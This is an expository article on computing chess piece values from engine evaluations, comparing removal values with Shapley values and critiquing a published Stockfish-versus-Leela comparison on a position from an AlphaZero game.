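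The score may plausibly flatten, but the change in version 15.1 can't explain much of the flattening. That change only introduced a divisor, and dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ratio of a queen's value to a pawn's. The divisor does rise when a queen is removed, but this lowers the score by only about 5%.

Training is a more likely cause. Stockfish's trainer passes the network's output and the target score through an S-shaped curve before comparing them. The curve maps +8 and +12 to almost the same value, so training does little to make the network distinguish them.

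Flattening alone also doesn't explain the rook's low value. By the beginner's count, a rook is worth 2 points more than a bishop, and a queen is worth 4 points more than a rook. In these data the differences are 35.5 and 211 centipawns, or about 18 and 53 per point. If the score simply flattened as losses grew, the difference per point would be smaller between rook and queen than between bishop and rook. The positions may be partly responsible, because they have about 23 pieces on average besides the kings, and at that stage many rooks still stand behind their own pawns.

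Searched values can also be extreme, so medians are safer than averages for summarizing them. In the Carlsen dataset, 1.6% of the values were more than five times the textbook value of the piece, and nearly all of those were for pawns. The Lichess blog post *The REAL value of chess pieces* describes a browser tool that computes removal values with Stockfish 16.1, also at depth 20. The tool gives values near 100 pawns to pieces whose absence would allow an unstoppable mate. In one puzzle, it gives a Black rook no value because White captures the rook in every sensible line.

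*PAWN* mainly aimed to predict removal values without calling an engine each time. A predictor given only a piece's type, colour and square was off by 78 centipawns on average, and one also given the rest of the board was off by 65. Even the smaller error is too large for comparing two evaluators, which may differ by less than that on a given piece.

### When two evaluators flatten differently

The handcrafted formula counts material in full, however far behind a side is. If the network's scores flatten as a side falls further behind, the two evaluators' removal values will differ even where they weigh the pieces in the same way.

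Suppose evaluator A counts every pawn of advantage in full. Evaluator B agrees with A up to an advantage of 3 pawns, but counts only a quarter of anything beyond that. Removing a knight from a level position changes both scores by 3. Removing a rook changes A's score by 5 and B's by 3 + 2/4 = 3.5. Removing a queen changes A's score by 9 and B's by 3 + 6/4 = 4.5. The two evaluators differ only in how they express a large advantage, so B's lower value for the queen doesn't mean that B underrates queens.

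The effect is harder to spot when one side is already ahead. Suppose White leads by 2 pawns and each side has an equally good rook. Removing White's rook lowers both A's and B's scores from +2 to −3, so both value it at 5. Removing Black's rook raises A's score to +7 but B's only to 3 + 4/4 = 4, so B values Black's rook at 2, compared with 5 for White's. In Sobczyk's example, White leads by 1.54 according to the network, so flattening may have widened the gap between the two queens' values.

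Multiplying all of B's scores by a constant doesn't remove the distortion, because the distortion depends on the size of the score. It is smaller in level positions and for pawns, knights and bishops. For rooks and queens, it is better to compare each piece with others of its type in the same evaluator. If the formula values a rook 20% above its own median for rooks in similar positions and the network values the same rook 10% below its median, the difference is much less likely to come from flattening.

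### Pieces that can't be removed

Removing a piece sometimes leaves a position that can't occur in chess. This happens when the side to move has a rook, bishop or queen aimed at the enemy king and the removed piece was the only one in between, as with the pawn on h4. Tang and colleagues give an example from the tie-breaks of the 2023 world championship, where Ding Liren had just placed a rook on g6 to shield his king. It was White's move, and removing the rook would have exposed the king on h7 to White's bishop on e4, so the method can't give the rook a value even though it was essential to Black's position.

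About 1% of the values in *PAWN* are missing, some because removing the piece would make the position illegal and some because Stockfish's search doesn't always behave the same way when it uses several processor threads. Tang and colleagues didn't check whether the gaps bias their results. The illegal removals aren't a random sample, since they involve pieces that block an attack on a king.

If removing a piece exposes the king of the side to move, the position is legal but that side is in check. For example, without Black's bishop on e8, White's queen on d8 attacks the king on g8. The old loop had no test for this and printed −1.62. But the "eval" command does not score a position where the side to move is in check, so the FEN method gives no handcrafted value for this bishop. A static score means little there anyway, because the player has to deal with the check first. It is best to leave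 the piece out for both evaluators.

Kings never get a removal value because the network's inputs depend on where the kings stand, so it can't score a board without them. The importance of a king's position shows up only indirectly, in the values of the pieces that attack or defend the king. Spinnato shows a game in which the best move was a quiet step by White's king, which no method that removes pieces could have identified.

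The rest of the FEN must also match the new board. If a rook is removed from its corner, the right to castle with it must be removed too. Losing that right can affect how the handcrafted formula scores the other rook, because the penalty for a rook trapped beside its king doubles once the king can no longer castle. The Python library python-chess flags wrong castling rights, an impossible en passant square and a king that the side to move could capture, so a script can check each position before sending it to an engine.

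Screening matters more with recent versions. According to Stockfish's FAQ, the program may crash when it receives an illegal position. Sobczyk (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260318-1949*, replaced the crash with a deliberate exit. Stockfish 19 prints "CRITICAL ERROR" with the reason and then shuts down, so one bad removal can stop a whole batch. The new check rejects positions that the engine may not be able to handle, but some illegal positions may still pass.

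Spinnato's program tries to repair illegal positions instead of skipping them. It gives the move to the other side, and if the position is still illegal, it assigns an expected score of 0.5, the same as a draw. Both steps affect the piece values. Without the h4 pawn, giving White the move makes Sobczyk's position legal, but the pawn's value then also includes the value of a turn. If White's expected score was 0.90 and the program assigns 0.5, the removed piece gets a value of 0.40, whether it was a pawn or a queen. Positions that can't be evaluated are rare when only one piece is removed at a time, so those values can be left blank.

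## Dividing the score among the pieces with Shapley values

In the king-safety example, a knight and a rook together add 242 points of danger, and removal values count 121 of them twice. The Shapley value adds half of those 121 points to what each piece contributes alone. This gives the knight 76 + 60.5 = 136.5 and the rook 45 + 60.5 = 105.5, which add up to 242.

Putting the pieces on the board one at a time gives the same numbers. The rook adds 45 points if it is placed first and 166 if it is placed after the knight, for an average of 105.5. With more pieces, a piece's Shapley value is still the average of what it adds over all possible orders.

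The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. According to *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008), it estimates a player's prospects in a game with several players and has become a central idea in the theory of cooperation. In chess, the pieces are the "players", and the score is divided among them.

### The formula

Let *n* be the number of pieces on the board other than the kings, and let *S* be a coalition, one subset of those pieces. The evaluator's score for a board with only the pieces in *S* and the two kings is *v*(*S*). The Shapley value of piece *i* is then

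Sh(*i*) = Σ *w*(*S*) · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

*w*(*S*) = |*S*|! · (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!

The sum runs over every coalition that doesn't contain *i*, including the empty one. The term in square brackets is what piece *i* adds when it joins *S*. The weight *w*(*S*) is the share of all orders in which exactly the pieces in *S* arrive before *i*. There are |*S*|! ways to arrange the pieces that come before *i*, (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ways to arrange those that come after, and *n*! orders altogether.

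Within any single order, each piece starts from the score that the previous piece left behind, so the gains add up to the full board's score minus the score of the bare kings. Averaging over the orders preserves that total:

sum of all Shapley values = *v*(all pieces) − *v*(kings only)

Engines treat two bare kings as a draw, an expected score of 0.5. The Shapley values of a position with an expected score of 0.7 therefore add up to 0.2. With static scores, the starting point is worth checking, because an evaluator may not score two kings as exactly level.

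Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied this rule to explaining computer predictions. They list four properties, and Shapley proved that no other rule has them all. Under three of these properties, the pieces' values add up to the correct total, two pieces that always add the same amount get the same value, and a piece that never changes the score gets zero.

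The fourth property, additivity, is especially useful for a handcrafted evaluator. If a score is the sum of several terms, a piece's Shapley value is the sum of its Shapley values for each term. A researcher who records all 13 terms for every coalition can therefore divide a rook's value exactly into material, mobility, king safety and the other terms. This works in internal units but not in expected score, because the conversion applies to the total.

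Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the expression "1 OR 1", which is true if either input is 1, to show what goes wrong without averaging. Hiding one input doesn't change the result, so a method that hides one input at a time gives both zero. The same happens with the two rooks that guard the back row. If losing both would lower the score by 8 pawns, whichever rook comes first in an order adds 8 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over all orders gives each rook a Shapley value of 4.

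### Two rooks against a queen

Suppose a board has two White rooks and a Black queen, and an evaluator adds 500 centipawns for each rook and subtracts 900 for the queen, for a total of +100. Each piece changes the total by the same amount regardless of the order in which the pieces are added, so its Shapley value equals its removal value: 500 for each rook and −900 for the queen.

The Lichess formula changes this. It turns the eight coalitions into six distinct expected scores:

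| Pieces besides the kings | Centipawns | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.500 |
| One rook | +500 | 0.863 |
| Two rooks | +1000 | 0.975 |
| Queen | −900 | 0.035 |
| Queen and one rook | −400 | 0.187 |
| Queen and two rooks | +100 | 0.591 |

The pieces can arrive in six orders. The next table shows what each adds to the expected score, calculated from unrounded figures:

| Order of arrival | Rook A | Rook B | Queen |
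|---|---|---|---|
| Rook A, rook B, queen | +0.363 | +0.112 | −0.384 |
| Rook A, queen, rook B | +0.363 | +0.404 | −0.676 |
| Rook B, rook A, queen | +0.112 | +0.363 | −0.384 |
| Rook B, queen, rook A | +0.404 | +0.363 | −0.676 |
| Queen, rook A, rook B | +0.151 | +0.404 | −0.465 |
| Queen, rook B, rook A | +0.404 | +0.151 | −0.465 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.300 | +0.300 | −0.509 |

Every row adds up to 0.091, apart from rounding, and so do the averages. This total is the score of 0.591 minus the 0.500 for bare kings.

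The removal values in expected score are +0.404 for each rook and −0.384 for the queen, so by this measure a rook matters more than the queen. The evaluator still counts a queen as 900 and a rook as 500. Removing a rook moves the score from +100 to −400, across the steep middle of the Lichess curve, while removing the queen moves it from +100 to +1000, mostly where the curve is nearly flat. The Shapley values still rank the queen above a rook because they also include boards where adding the queen turns a winning position into a losing one.

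They don't escape the curve altogether, though. Suppose a second evaluator has the same priorities but writes every score half as large, with 250 for a rook and −450 for the queen:

| | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator, Shapley value | +0.300 | −0.509 |
| Second evaluator, Shapley value | +0.198 | −0.349 |
| First evaluator, removal value | +0.404 | −0.384 |
| Second evaluator, removal value | +0.222 | −0.317 |

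The queen's Shapley value falls by almost a third. The removal values even differ on which piece matters more. Someone who compared the two evaluators this way would report that they value queens differently, when they differ only in the size of their unit.

Fitting the Lichess constant separately for each evaluator removes this error, because the second evaluator's constant would be twice as large. Computing the values in internal units, or in log-odds after the fit, also avoids the effect of the curve's bend. The documentation of SHAP, a Python library for Shapley explanations, calls log-odds "more naturally additive" and describes an option for using them. In the example, a rook is worth 1.84 in log-odds and the queen −3.31, the same ratio as 500 to −900.

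### Spinnato's procedure

Spinnato presented the method for chess at a workshop in October 2025. His program keeps both kings on the board and treats every other piece as a player. For each position, it uses SHAP to draw at most 10,000 altered positions. Stockfish 17.1 evaluates the full position for 5 seconds and each altered position for 0.1 seconds. The Lichess formula turns each evaluation into an expected score.

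The values therefore describe Stockfish's evaluator and search together, as those of Tang and colleagues do. The longer search of the full position has little effect because the full board's score enters every piece's value with weight 1/*n*. If the extra time raises that score by 0.10 in a position with ten pieces, each piece's value rises by 0.01.

His first example puts the two rooks against the queen in an actual position. White has a king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4, Black has a king on c7 and a queen on c6, and it is White's move. Spinnato prints the scores of all eight boards, so readers can check the result. The full board is level at 0.500. Stockfish scores a lone rook at 0.983 on e4 and 0.980 on e3, both rooks without the queen at 0.997, and the lone queen at 0.017. With the queen against one rook, the score is 0.277 if the rook is on e4 and 0.283 if it is on e3.

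From these scores the formula gives +0.28 for each rook and −0.56 for the queen, as in Spinnato's figure. They add up to zero, as they should for a level position. The removal values are about +0.22 for each rook and −0.50 for the queen, which add up to −0.06. (For the e3 rook, Spinnato's web page prints the subtraction 50 − 27.7 as 23.3, a slip for 22.3.)

Here removal doesn't reverse the order. The additive evaluator had White a pawn ahead on the full board, but Stockfish scores that position as level. From there, losing the queen lowers Black's score by half a point, while White still has some chance after losing one rook. Stockfish's search also finds that a lone rook wins by force against a bare king, whereas the Lichess curve converts 500 centipawns to less than a certain win.

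More than half of the e4 rook's value of 0.28 comes from the board where the rook joins only the two kings, even though that board has little to do with a fight between two rooks and a queen. The rook's gain there is 0.483, and the board has a third of the weight, so it contributes 0.161.

### How sampling replaces the full sum

The number of coalitions doubles with each added piece. Ten pieces give 1,024 boards, 20 give about a million, and the 30 in the starting position give about a billion. Spinnato puts the practical limit near 14 pieces, for which the calculation took about five minutes on a laptop.

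Sampling avoids scoring every board. The procedure of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which SHAP's sampling tool extends, goes like this for one piece:

1. Draw a random order of all the pieces.
2. Set up the board with only the pieces that come before the chosen piece, and score it.
3. Add the chosen piece and score the board again.
4. Record the difference, then repeat with a new order.

The estimate is the average of the differences over *m* repetitions. Its typical error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √*m*, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated that, in the worst case, 99% of estimates fall within 0.01 of the true value after about 65,000 samples per input. In their tests, about a thousand were usually enough for a reasonably small error.

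Spinnato's limit of 10,000 boards allows only about 357 samples for each of 14 pieces, because each sample takes two boards. In the rooks-and-queen position, the differences for the e4 rook have a standard deviation of 0.16. With the same spread, 357 samples would give a typical error of about 0.009. Chance could then easily produce a gap of 0.02 between two pieces, but not a gap of 0.2.

The Python library shapiq describes a method from Castro and colleagues that gets more samples from the same number of boards by recording the gain of every piece along each random order. With 14 pieces, each order needs 13 new boards, because the bare kings and the full position are the same in every order. 10,000 boards therefore give 769 samples for every piece instead of 357. The gains in each order add up to the right total, so the estimates do too.

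Sampling is unnecessary for positions with few pieces. Thirteen pieces have 8,192 coalitions, fewer than the 10,000 boards Spinnato allows. His trapped-rook example has ten pieces and needs only 1,024 scores for an exact answer. Exact values also reveal ties. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) points out, for a seven-player case with all 128 coalitions known, that no amount of sampling can establish an order between two players whose true values are equal. Sampling usually produces a small, meaningless difference between two rooks that are worth exactly the same.

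Static evaluators make exact values practical for much fuller boards, because they don't need 0.1 seconds per position. At 100,000 boards a second, evaluating all the coalitions of 20 pieces would take about ten seconds, and those of the starting position about three hours. When there are too many boards to evaluate, or a search makes each one slow, a comparison should at least use the same random orders for both evaluators. Some of the sampling error then affects both sets of values equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

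Newer estimators are designed to get more information from each scored board. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) sorts current estimators into three families: those that use each scored coalition in every player's estimate, those that fit a simple model to the scores, and those that fit a model and then correct its errors by sampling. All three reach the exact values as the number of boards approaches the full set. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead chooses the next coalition by how informative its score is likely to be. In an example with three players, two of whom interact, it picks that pair, while samplers that consider only coalition size treat all three pairs alike. This could help in chess when a few pieces attack the king together and most of the others hardly matter, provided scoring each board takes enough computation to justify the extra calculation.

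### A trapped rook and other examples

Spinnato's clearest example is an ending in which each side has a rook and four pawns. White is winning, with an expected score of 0.975. White's rook on b2 adds 0.56 to White's expected score, while Black's rook on b5 subtracts only 0.32. Spinnato attributes the gap to mobility, because the surrounding pawns leave Black's rook few squares.

A small calculation suggests that White's large lead, which puts the position on the flat end of the Lichess curve, explains little of the gap. Suppose an additive evaluator counts each side's rook as 500 and gives White another 1000 for everything else, treated as a single block. The expected score is again 0.975. The Shapley values are +0.222 for White's rook and −0.207 for Black's, a difference of about 7%, whereas Spinnato's 0.56 is 75% larger than 0.32. The removal values would be +0.112 and −0.021, a more than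 fivefold difference between equal rooks.

But another cause could produce a gap of that size. The pawn on b3 is the only piece between the two rooks, and neither rook has a defender. On any board with both rooks and without that pawn, the side to move can take the other side's rook. In one of the six orders, White's rook joins a board that has Black's rook but not the pawn, and in another, Black's rook joins a board that has White's rook but not the pawn. If it is White's move, these boards raise the value of White's rook and lower the value of Black's, regardless of the rooks' mobility. If it is Black's move, they do the opposite and hide part of the value lost by being trapped. Scoring every board with each side to move, where both versions are legal, would separate the two effects.

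The averaging also reduces how much the rook's lack of room, the focus of the example, affects its value. Black's rook has little room because of pawns on squares such as a5 and b6, but many coalitions lack one or both of them, which gives the rook more freedom. Its value of 0.32 therefore averages boards where it is trapped with boards where it is fairly active.

Two of the other examples match what chess players would expect. In an open ending that White is winning, the White bishop has a value of 0.36 and the Black knight 0.26. In an ending from the game Melkumyan–Gabuzyan (2016), where White's bishop has little scope and Black is winning, the knight has 0.40 and the bishop 0.27. In a third position, a White bishop pins Black's queen to the king, and the queen contributes only 0.23 to Black's side, less than the rook's 0.27. Spinnato chose these positions to illustrate known themes, so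 they show that the values can reflect a theme but not how often they do.

A low value can also mislead, because expected score doesn't distinguish a quick win from a slow one. In a puzzle where White mates in two moves, White's knight gets only +0.02, and Spinnato suggests that a player looking for the solution can set it aside. But White also has a queen and a rook, which win on most boards with or without the knight, so the knight could get a low value even if the mate in two requires it.

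### The pawn that blocks its own rook

In the example Spinnato calls the self-blocking pawn, White is losing, with an expected score of 0.031:

`Q7/3rpkp1/4p1p1/8/2K2P2/5R2/8/6q1 w - - 0 1`

White's pawn on f4 gets −0.16, making it more harmful to White than any of Black's four pawns, the most harmful of which gets −0.09. Spinnato explains that the f4 pawn blocks White's own rook on f3, and that without it White would be checkmating Black.

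The board shows this, but also a difficulty. As with the h4 pawn in Sobczyk's example, removing the f4 pawn makes the position illegal, because the rook on f3 then attacks the king on f7 while it is White's turn. Spinnato's program therefore gives Black the move. Black's king has no escape and no piece can block the rook, so Black is checkmated. The pawn's removal value is about 0.03 − 1 = −0.97, and it depends entirely on the change of turn.

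The repair affects 128 of the 512 boards, because every coalition that contains the rook but not the pawn is illegal. In half of all orders, the rook arrives before the pawn, so the pawn's gain is the difference between the score of a board with White to move and that of a board with Black to move. In the other half, the rook isn't there yet, so the pawn doesn't block it. If the pawn helps White a little on those boards, as an extra pawn usually would, the repaired boards must account for more than all of the −0.16.

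So the example supports the idea that the pawn is in the way, but −0.16 is weak evidence of how Stockfish values it. The number could be quite different if the program gave every illegal board a score of 0.5 instead. When removing a piece makes the board illegal, its removal value can be left blank, but the Shapley formula needs a score for every coalition, so it requires a rule for missing scores. Reporting how many boards needed repair, and what the values would be under another rule, would show how much the results depend on that choice.

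Removing pieces can also leave a board with no static score. In the rooks-and-queen position, removing the e4 rook opens the diagonal from Black's queen on c6 to White's king on f3. White is then in check, so Stockfish's "eval" command gives no score if it is White's move, and the position is illegal if it is Black's. Two of the eight boards therefore have no ordinary static score, although Spinnato's searches could handle them. One solution is to run the same short search with both evaluators from every board in check, just far enough to resolve the check. Another is to choose positions where few lines towards the kings can open.

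### An average over many boards

Spinnato warns that a piece's Shapley value can differ from the effect of removing the piece, and the weights in the formula show how large the difference can be. The coalitions of each size have a total weight of 1/*n*. The current board without piece *i* is the only coalition of size *n* − 1, so the effect of removing the piece has a weight of 1/*n* in the Shapley value. In Sobczyk's position with 23 pieces, that is about 4%. Slightly more than half of the weight goes to boards with 11 or fewer other pieces.

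In a crowded middlegame, most of a rook's Shapley value comes from emptier boards, where files are more often open and kings have fewer defenders. The game may never resemble these boards, and many of them couldn't be reached from the current position by legal moves.

This matters when two evaluators disagree. Suppose a position has 20 pieces besides the kings, and evaluators A and B give identical scores to every board that keeps more than ten of them. On boards with ten or fewer, B gives 100 centipawns more whenever a certain White rook is present. Every removal value is the same for both evaluators. Yet the rook's Shapley value is 50 centipawns higher in B, because half of the weight falls on boards where the bonus applies. The other pieces' values are together 50 centipawns lower, because the total must stay the same. The evaluators therefore disagree about endings rather than the current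 middlegame. If the removal values agree and the Shapley values don't, the cause lies in how the evaluators score boards with several pieces missing.

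## Comparing the two sets of piece values in one position

Comparing two evaluators in one position comes down to subtracting one list of piece values from another. Both lists have to come from the same procedure, or a difference in settings will look like a difference between the evaluators. The steps are:

1. Score the full position with both evaluators and check that the two expected scores lie within the tolerance.
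2. Score the two bare kings with both evaluators.
3. Compute both sets of values from the same boards, with the same side to move, the same rule for illegal boards and the same unit.
4. Subtract the second evaluator's value from the first's for each piece.
5. Report how well the evaluators agree on the order of the pieces, and how much of the score they credit to different pieces.

Scores are from White's side, so a positive difference means the first evaluator's value for the piece is more favourable to White than the second's. If the piece is a Black queen, the first evaluator rates it as worth less to Black.

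### Measuring agreement

Spearman's rank correlation measures agreement on the order. Number each evaluator's pieces from most to least valuable, and let *d* be the difference between a piece's two places. With *n* pieces and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The result, ρ, is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, used ρ to compare explanations of different models and called a disagreement substantial when ρ was below 0.5.

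That threshold can mislead in chess because White's pieces mostly have positive values and Black's mostly negative ones, so any two evaluators agree on much of the order. Suppose each side has eight pieces, and the evaluators rank each side's pieces in exactly opposite orders. Ranking all 16 together by signed value still gives ρ = 0.51. Ranking the two sides separately gives −1 for each, which describes the evaluators' disagreement much better.

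Most readers look only at the top of a ranked list. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines "feature agreement" as the fraction of the top *k* features that two explanations share. Its stricter "signed rank agreement" counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign and rank in both lists.

The total shifted measures how large the differences are, which the measures above do not. Let *G* be the sum of the positive differences and *L* the sum of the sizes of the negative ones. The total shifted is the smaller of *G* and *L*, and it is the amount of score that one evaluator credits to some pieces and the other credits to different pieces.

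### Why the differences add up to zero

An evaluator's Shapley values add up to its score for the full board minus its score for the bare kings. Write *D*(*i*) for the difference between the two evaluators' values for piece *i*. Subtracting one total from the other gives

Σ *D*(*i*) = [*v*₁(all pieces) − *v*₂(all pieces)] − [*v*₁(kings only) − *v*₂(kings only)]

The first bracket is zero when the verdicts are equal, and the second is zero when the bare kings get the same score. When both are zero, the differences add up to zero and *G* equals *L*. If one evaluator then gives a knight 0.05 more than the other does, it must give the remaining pieces 0.05 less in total. If the verdicts can differ by up to 0.03, the sum can be anywhere between -0.03 and 0.03.

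This limits what a single difference can show. If only two pieces are on the board besides the kings, their differences are equal in size and opposite in sign, so reporting the second adds no information. With more pieces, a knight's higher value might reflect a real disagreement about the knight, or it might only offset a disagreement about a rook. We can't tell which by subtracting one set of values from the other.

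Removal values have no such constraint, because they don't add up to the score in the first place.

### A second evaluator for two rooks and a queen

The evaluator in the earlier example counts 500 centipawns for each White rook and 900 for the Black queen. A second evaluator could count 450 for a rook and 800 for the queen. Its total is 450 + 450 − 800 = +100, the same as before, so both evaluators give White an expected score of 0.591.

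The second evaluator's scores for the eight boards are:

| Pieces besides the kings | Centipawns | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.500 |
| One rook | +450 | 0.840 |
| Two rooks | +900 | 0.965 |
| Queen | −800 | 0.050 |
| Queen and one rook | −350 | 0.216 |
| Queen and two rooks | +100 | 0.591 |

Averaging over the six orders, as before, gives these Shapley values (the differences come from unrounded figures):

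| Piece | First evaluator | Second evaluator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook A | +0.300 | +0.287 | +0.013 |
| Rook B | +0.300 | +0.287 | +0.013 |
| Queen | −0.509 | −0.482 | −0.026 |
| Total | +0.091 | +0.091 | 0.000 |

The total shifted is 0.026, which looks surprisingly small because the evaluators differ by a full pawn over the queen and a pawn is worth 0.091 near equality. The total is small because the queen often joins a board where the Lichess curve is flat. Its effect differs between the evaluators by 0.015 when it joins the bare kings and by 0.011 when it joins both rooks. The difference reaches 0.053 only when the queen joins a single rook and turns a winning position into a losing one. The average of the three differences is 0.026.

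Sampling error can easily hide a difference of that size. With the 357 samples per piece calculated earlier, each estimate had a typical error of about 0.009, and the difference between two independent estimates would have a typical error of about 0.012. In centipawns, the same comparison gives +50, +50 and −100, because the curve does not shrink the differences.

The removal values of the same two evaluators differ by +0.030 for each rook and −0.011 for the queen. These differences add up to +0.049, even though the evaluators' verdicts are identical. They also make the rooks look like the main disagreement.

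A third evaluator might value the pieces in the same proportions as the first but make every score a tenth smaller, with 450 for a rook, 810 for the queen and a total of +90. Its expected score is 0.582, well within the tolerance of the first evaluator's 0.591. Its Shapley values are +0.285 for each rook and −0.488 for the queen, close to those of the second evaluator. So evaluators with matching verdicts can still have different scales, because even a sizeable difference in scale hardly changes the verdict when a position is nearly level.

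### Stockfish and Leela on one of AlphaZero's games

Spinnato published a comparison of this kind, between Stockfish 17.1 and Leela 0.31.2. The position comes from a game that he describes as the third between Stockfish and AlphaZero, from 2018. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, had already printed the game in December 2017, as the third of ten examples. AlphaZero has White, and Black has just played 50...a5:

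`5rkq/3prp1p/5RpP/p1p5/5Q2/1B4P1/P4PK1/8 w - - 0 51`

Black is ahead 25 to 21 by the beginner's count, but Black's queen is stuck in the corner on h8. It can capture the rook on f6, which White's queen protects, or move to g7, where a pawn can take it. Both moves lose the queen, and White won ten moves later.

Spinnato's figure gives values for nine pieces and combines the other seven, all pawns:

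| Piece | Stockfish 17.1 | Leela 0.31.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White queen f4 | +0.58 | +0.56 | +0.02 |
| White rook f6 | +0.41 | +0.35 | +0.06 |
| White bishop b3 | +0.19 | +0.19 | 0.00 |
| White pawn h6 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| Black queen h8 | −0.30 | −0.35 | +0.05 |
| Black rook e7 | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| Black rook f8 | −0.22 | −0.25 | +0.03 |
| Black pawn a5 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
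| Black pawn g6 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Seven other pawns | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Expected score minus 0.5 | +0.406 | +0.171 | +0.235 |

Spinnato concludes that the engines agree that White stands better but differ significantly on how important individual pieces are. He points to the rook on f6 and the queen on h8, whose values have magnitudes of 0.41 and 0.30 in Stockfish but are both 0.35 in Leela.

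The numbers do show that contrast, but the two overall scores don't match. Stockfish gives White 0.906 and Leela gives 0.671, a gap nearly eight times the tolerance of 0.03. The differences between their piece values therefore add up to about 0.235 instead of zero, and in almost all of them Stockfish's value is better for White. *G* is 0.25 and *L* is 0.01, so hardly any score moves from one piece to another, though combining seven pawns could hide some that does.

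The difference in overall evaluation also explains part of the contrast between rook and queen. White's pieces together must outweigh Black's by 0.406 in Stockfish's values but by only 0.171 in Leela's. When a higher evaluation for White is divided among the pieces, one possible result is that a White rook's value rises relative to a Black queen's.

The two engines rank the pieces in nearly the same order. White's four named pieces are ranked identically (ρ = 1), and among Black's five, only the two rooks change places (ρ = 0.9). The three largest values belong to the same pieces in the same order, with the same signs. For comparison, Thackshanaramana found that 76.8% of model pairs with the same prediction differed in at least one of their top three features. Those models predicted outcomes such as income and criminal reoffending, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it makes "diverge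 significantly" hard to defend here. Years of training on Leela's scores may be one reason Stockfish's network agrees with Leela so closely.

### What the published comparison leaves out

Spinnato compared two neural networks, each with its own search, rather than a neural network and a handcrafted evaluator. Stockfish's developers had removed the handcrafted evaluator before they released version 17.1.

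Spinnato's figure takes only its position from AlphaZero's game against Stockfish 8. The Stockfish in the figure is not the one that played in that game. Silver and colleagues describe Stockfish 8 as scoring positions with a weighted sum of handcrafted features, so a reader who knows the match and assumes the figure uses the same engine could mistake the example for a comparison of handcrafted and neural evaluators.

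The end of the game gives a clue to how Stockfish, the older program, scored the position. Silver and colleagues had Stockfish resign once its score had stayed at −9.00 or worse for ten consecutive moves, and this game ended after White's 60th move. If that rule ended the game and counted Stockfish's own moves, Stockfish had scored its position at −9.00 or worse since about move 50. Those scores came from searching for a minute per move, so they don't show how the formula alone would have scored the board, let alone the rook on f6.

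Some of Leela's settings are missing too. Spinnato gives the version number, 0.31.2, but this doesn't identify the evaluator because the program reads its network from a separate file, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page explains. He gives his time limits when he introduces Stockfish as his main engine, but doesn't say whether Leela had the same limits or what hardware it ran on. Repeating the comparison would require all of these details. The example is only a preliminary comparison, and Spinnato's own web page lists engine comparison among possible future work.

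The position also has 16 pieces besides the kings, two more than his practical limit for an exact calculation. That makes 65,536 possible boards, of which his program sampled at most 10,000. A quarter of all the boards are illegal with White to move. Only the pawn on f7 stands between White's bishop on b3 and Black's king on g8, so every board with the bishop but without the pawn leaves Black in check on White's turn. The program then gives Black the move. It does this for both engines, but they may assign different values to having the move.

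### Four explanations for the gap

A gap like the one over the rook and queen could come from different heuristics, from look-ahead, from scales or from noise.

Stockfish's network might score the shut-in queen as better for White than Leela's does. The effect depends on both the rook and the queen, because the rook on f6 blocks the queen's long diagonal, and the Shapley value splits such an effect equally between the two pieces. If Stockfish's score included 0.11 more for it, the rook's value would rise by 0.055 and the queen's would move by 0.055 in White's favour, close to the observed differences of 0.06 and 0.05. Both differences may therefore come from a single disagreement about how bad it is for a queen to have nowhere to go. This explanation fits the figures well, but it's a guess made after seeing them.

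In the game, White planned to bring a pawn to g5, where it would protect the rook on f6. A search deep enough to find this plan will score the position higher than one that isn't. One winning line can raise Stockfish's score at once, but Leela's score is an average, so it rises only as its search returns to that line repeatedly.

Equal time limits wouldn't help, since Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80 thousand in the match that Silver and colleagues describe. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reports an attempt to match engines by playing strength instead. Stockfish with its network needed about 81,000 positions per search to reach the strength of Leela in that study's configuration. A researcher could use a similar adjustment for piece values, although equal strength in ordinary games doesn't ensure equal skill on boards with half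 the pieces missing.

**Scales.** Undoing the Lichess conversion gives about +6.2 pawns for Stockfish and +1.9 for Leela. The two evaluations agree on Stockfish's self-play curve, where both correspond to an expected score above 0.99. If Leela was using its default score, +1.9 means a good chance of winning. With the spread from the sample analysis in Leela's documentation, it corresponds to an expected score of about 0.77, compared with 0.67 under the Lichess conversion. Some of the gap between the evaluations therefore comes from converting Leela's probabilities to centipawns and then applying a curve fitted to human games. Using Leela's expected score directly would have avoided both conversions.

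*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* notes another difference in scale. Leela assigns its most extreme values only when it has found a forced mate, which makes differences between Stockfish's scores look larger than differences between Leela's. Boards with several pieces missing are often completely winning for one side, so this difference could affect a large part of every Shapley value.

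Dividing 10,000 boards evenly among 16 pieces allows about 312 samples for each. If the gains vary as much here as in the rooks-and-queen position, the difference between two estimates would have a typical error of about 0.013, and the rook's difference of 0.06 would be more than four times that. But that position had only three pieces, so the gains may vary more here. If they vary twice as much, the typical error is about 0.026, and the rook's difference is a little over twice that.

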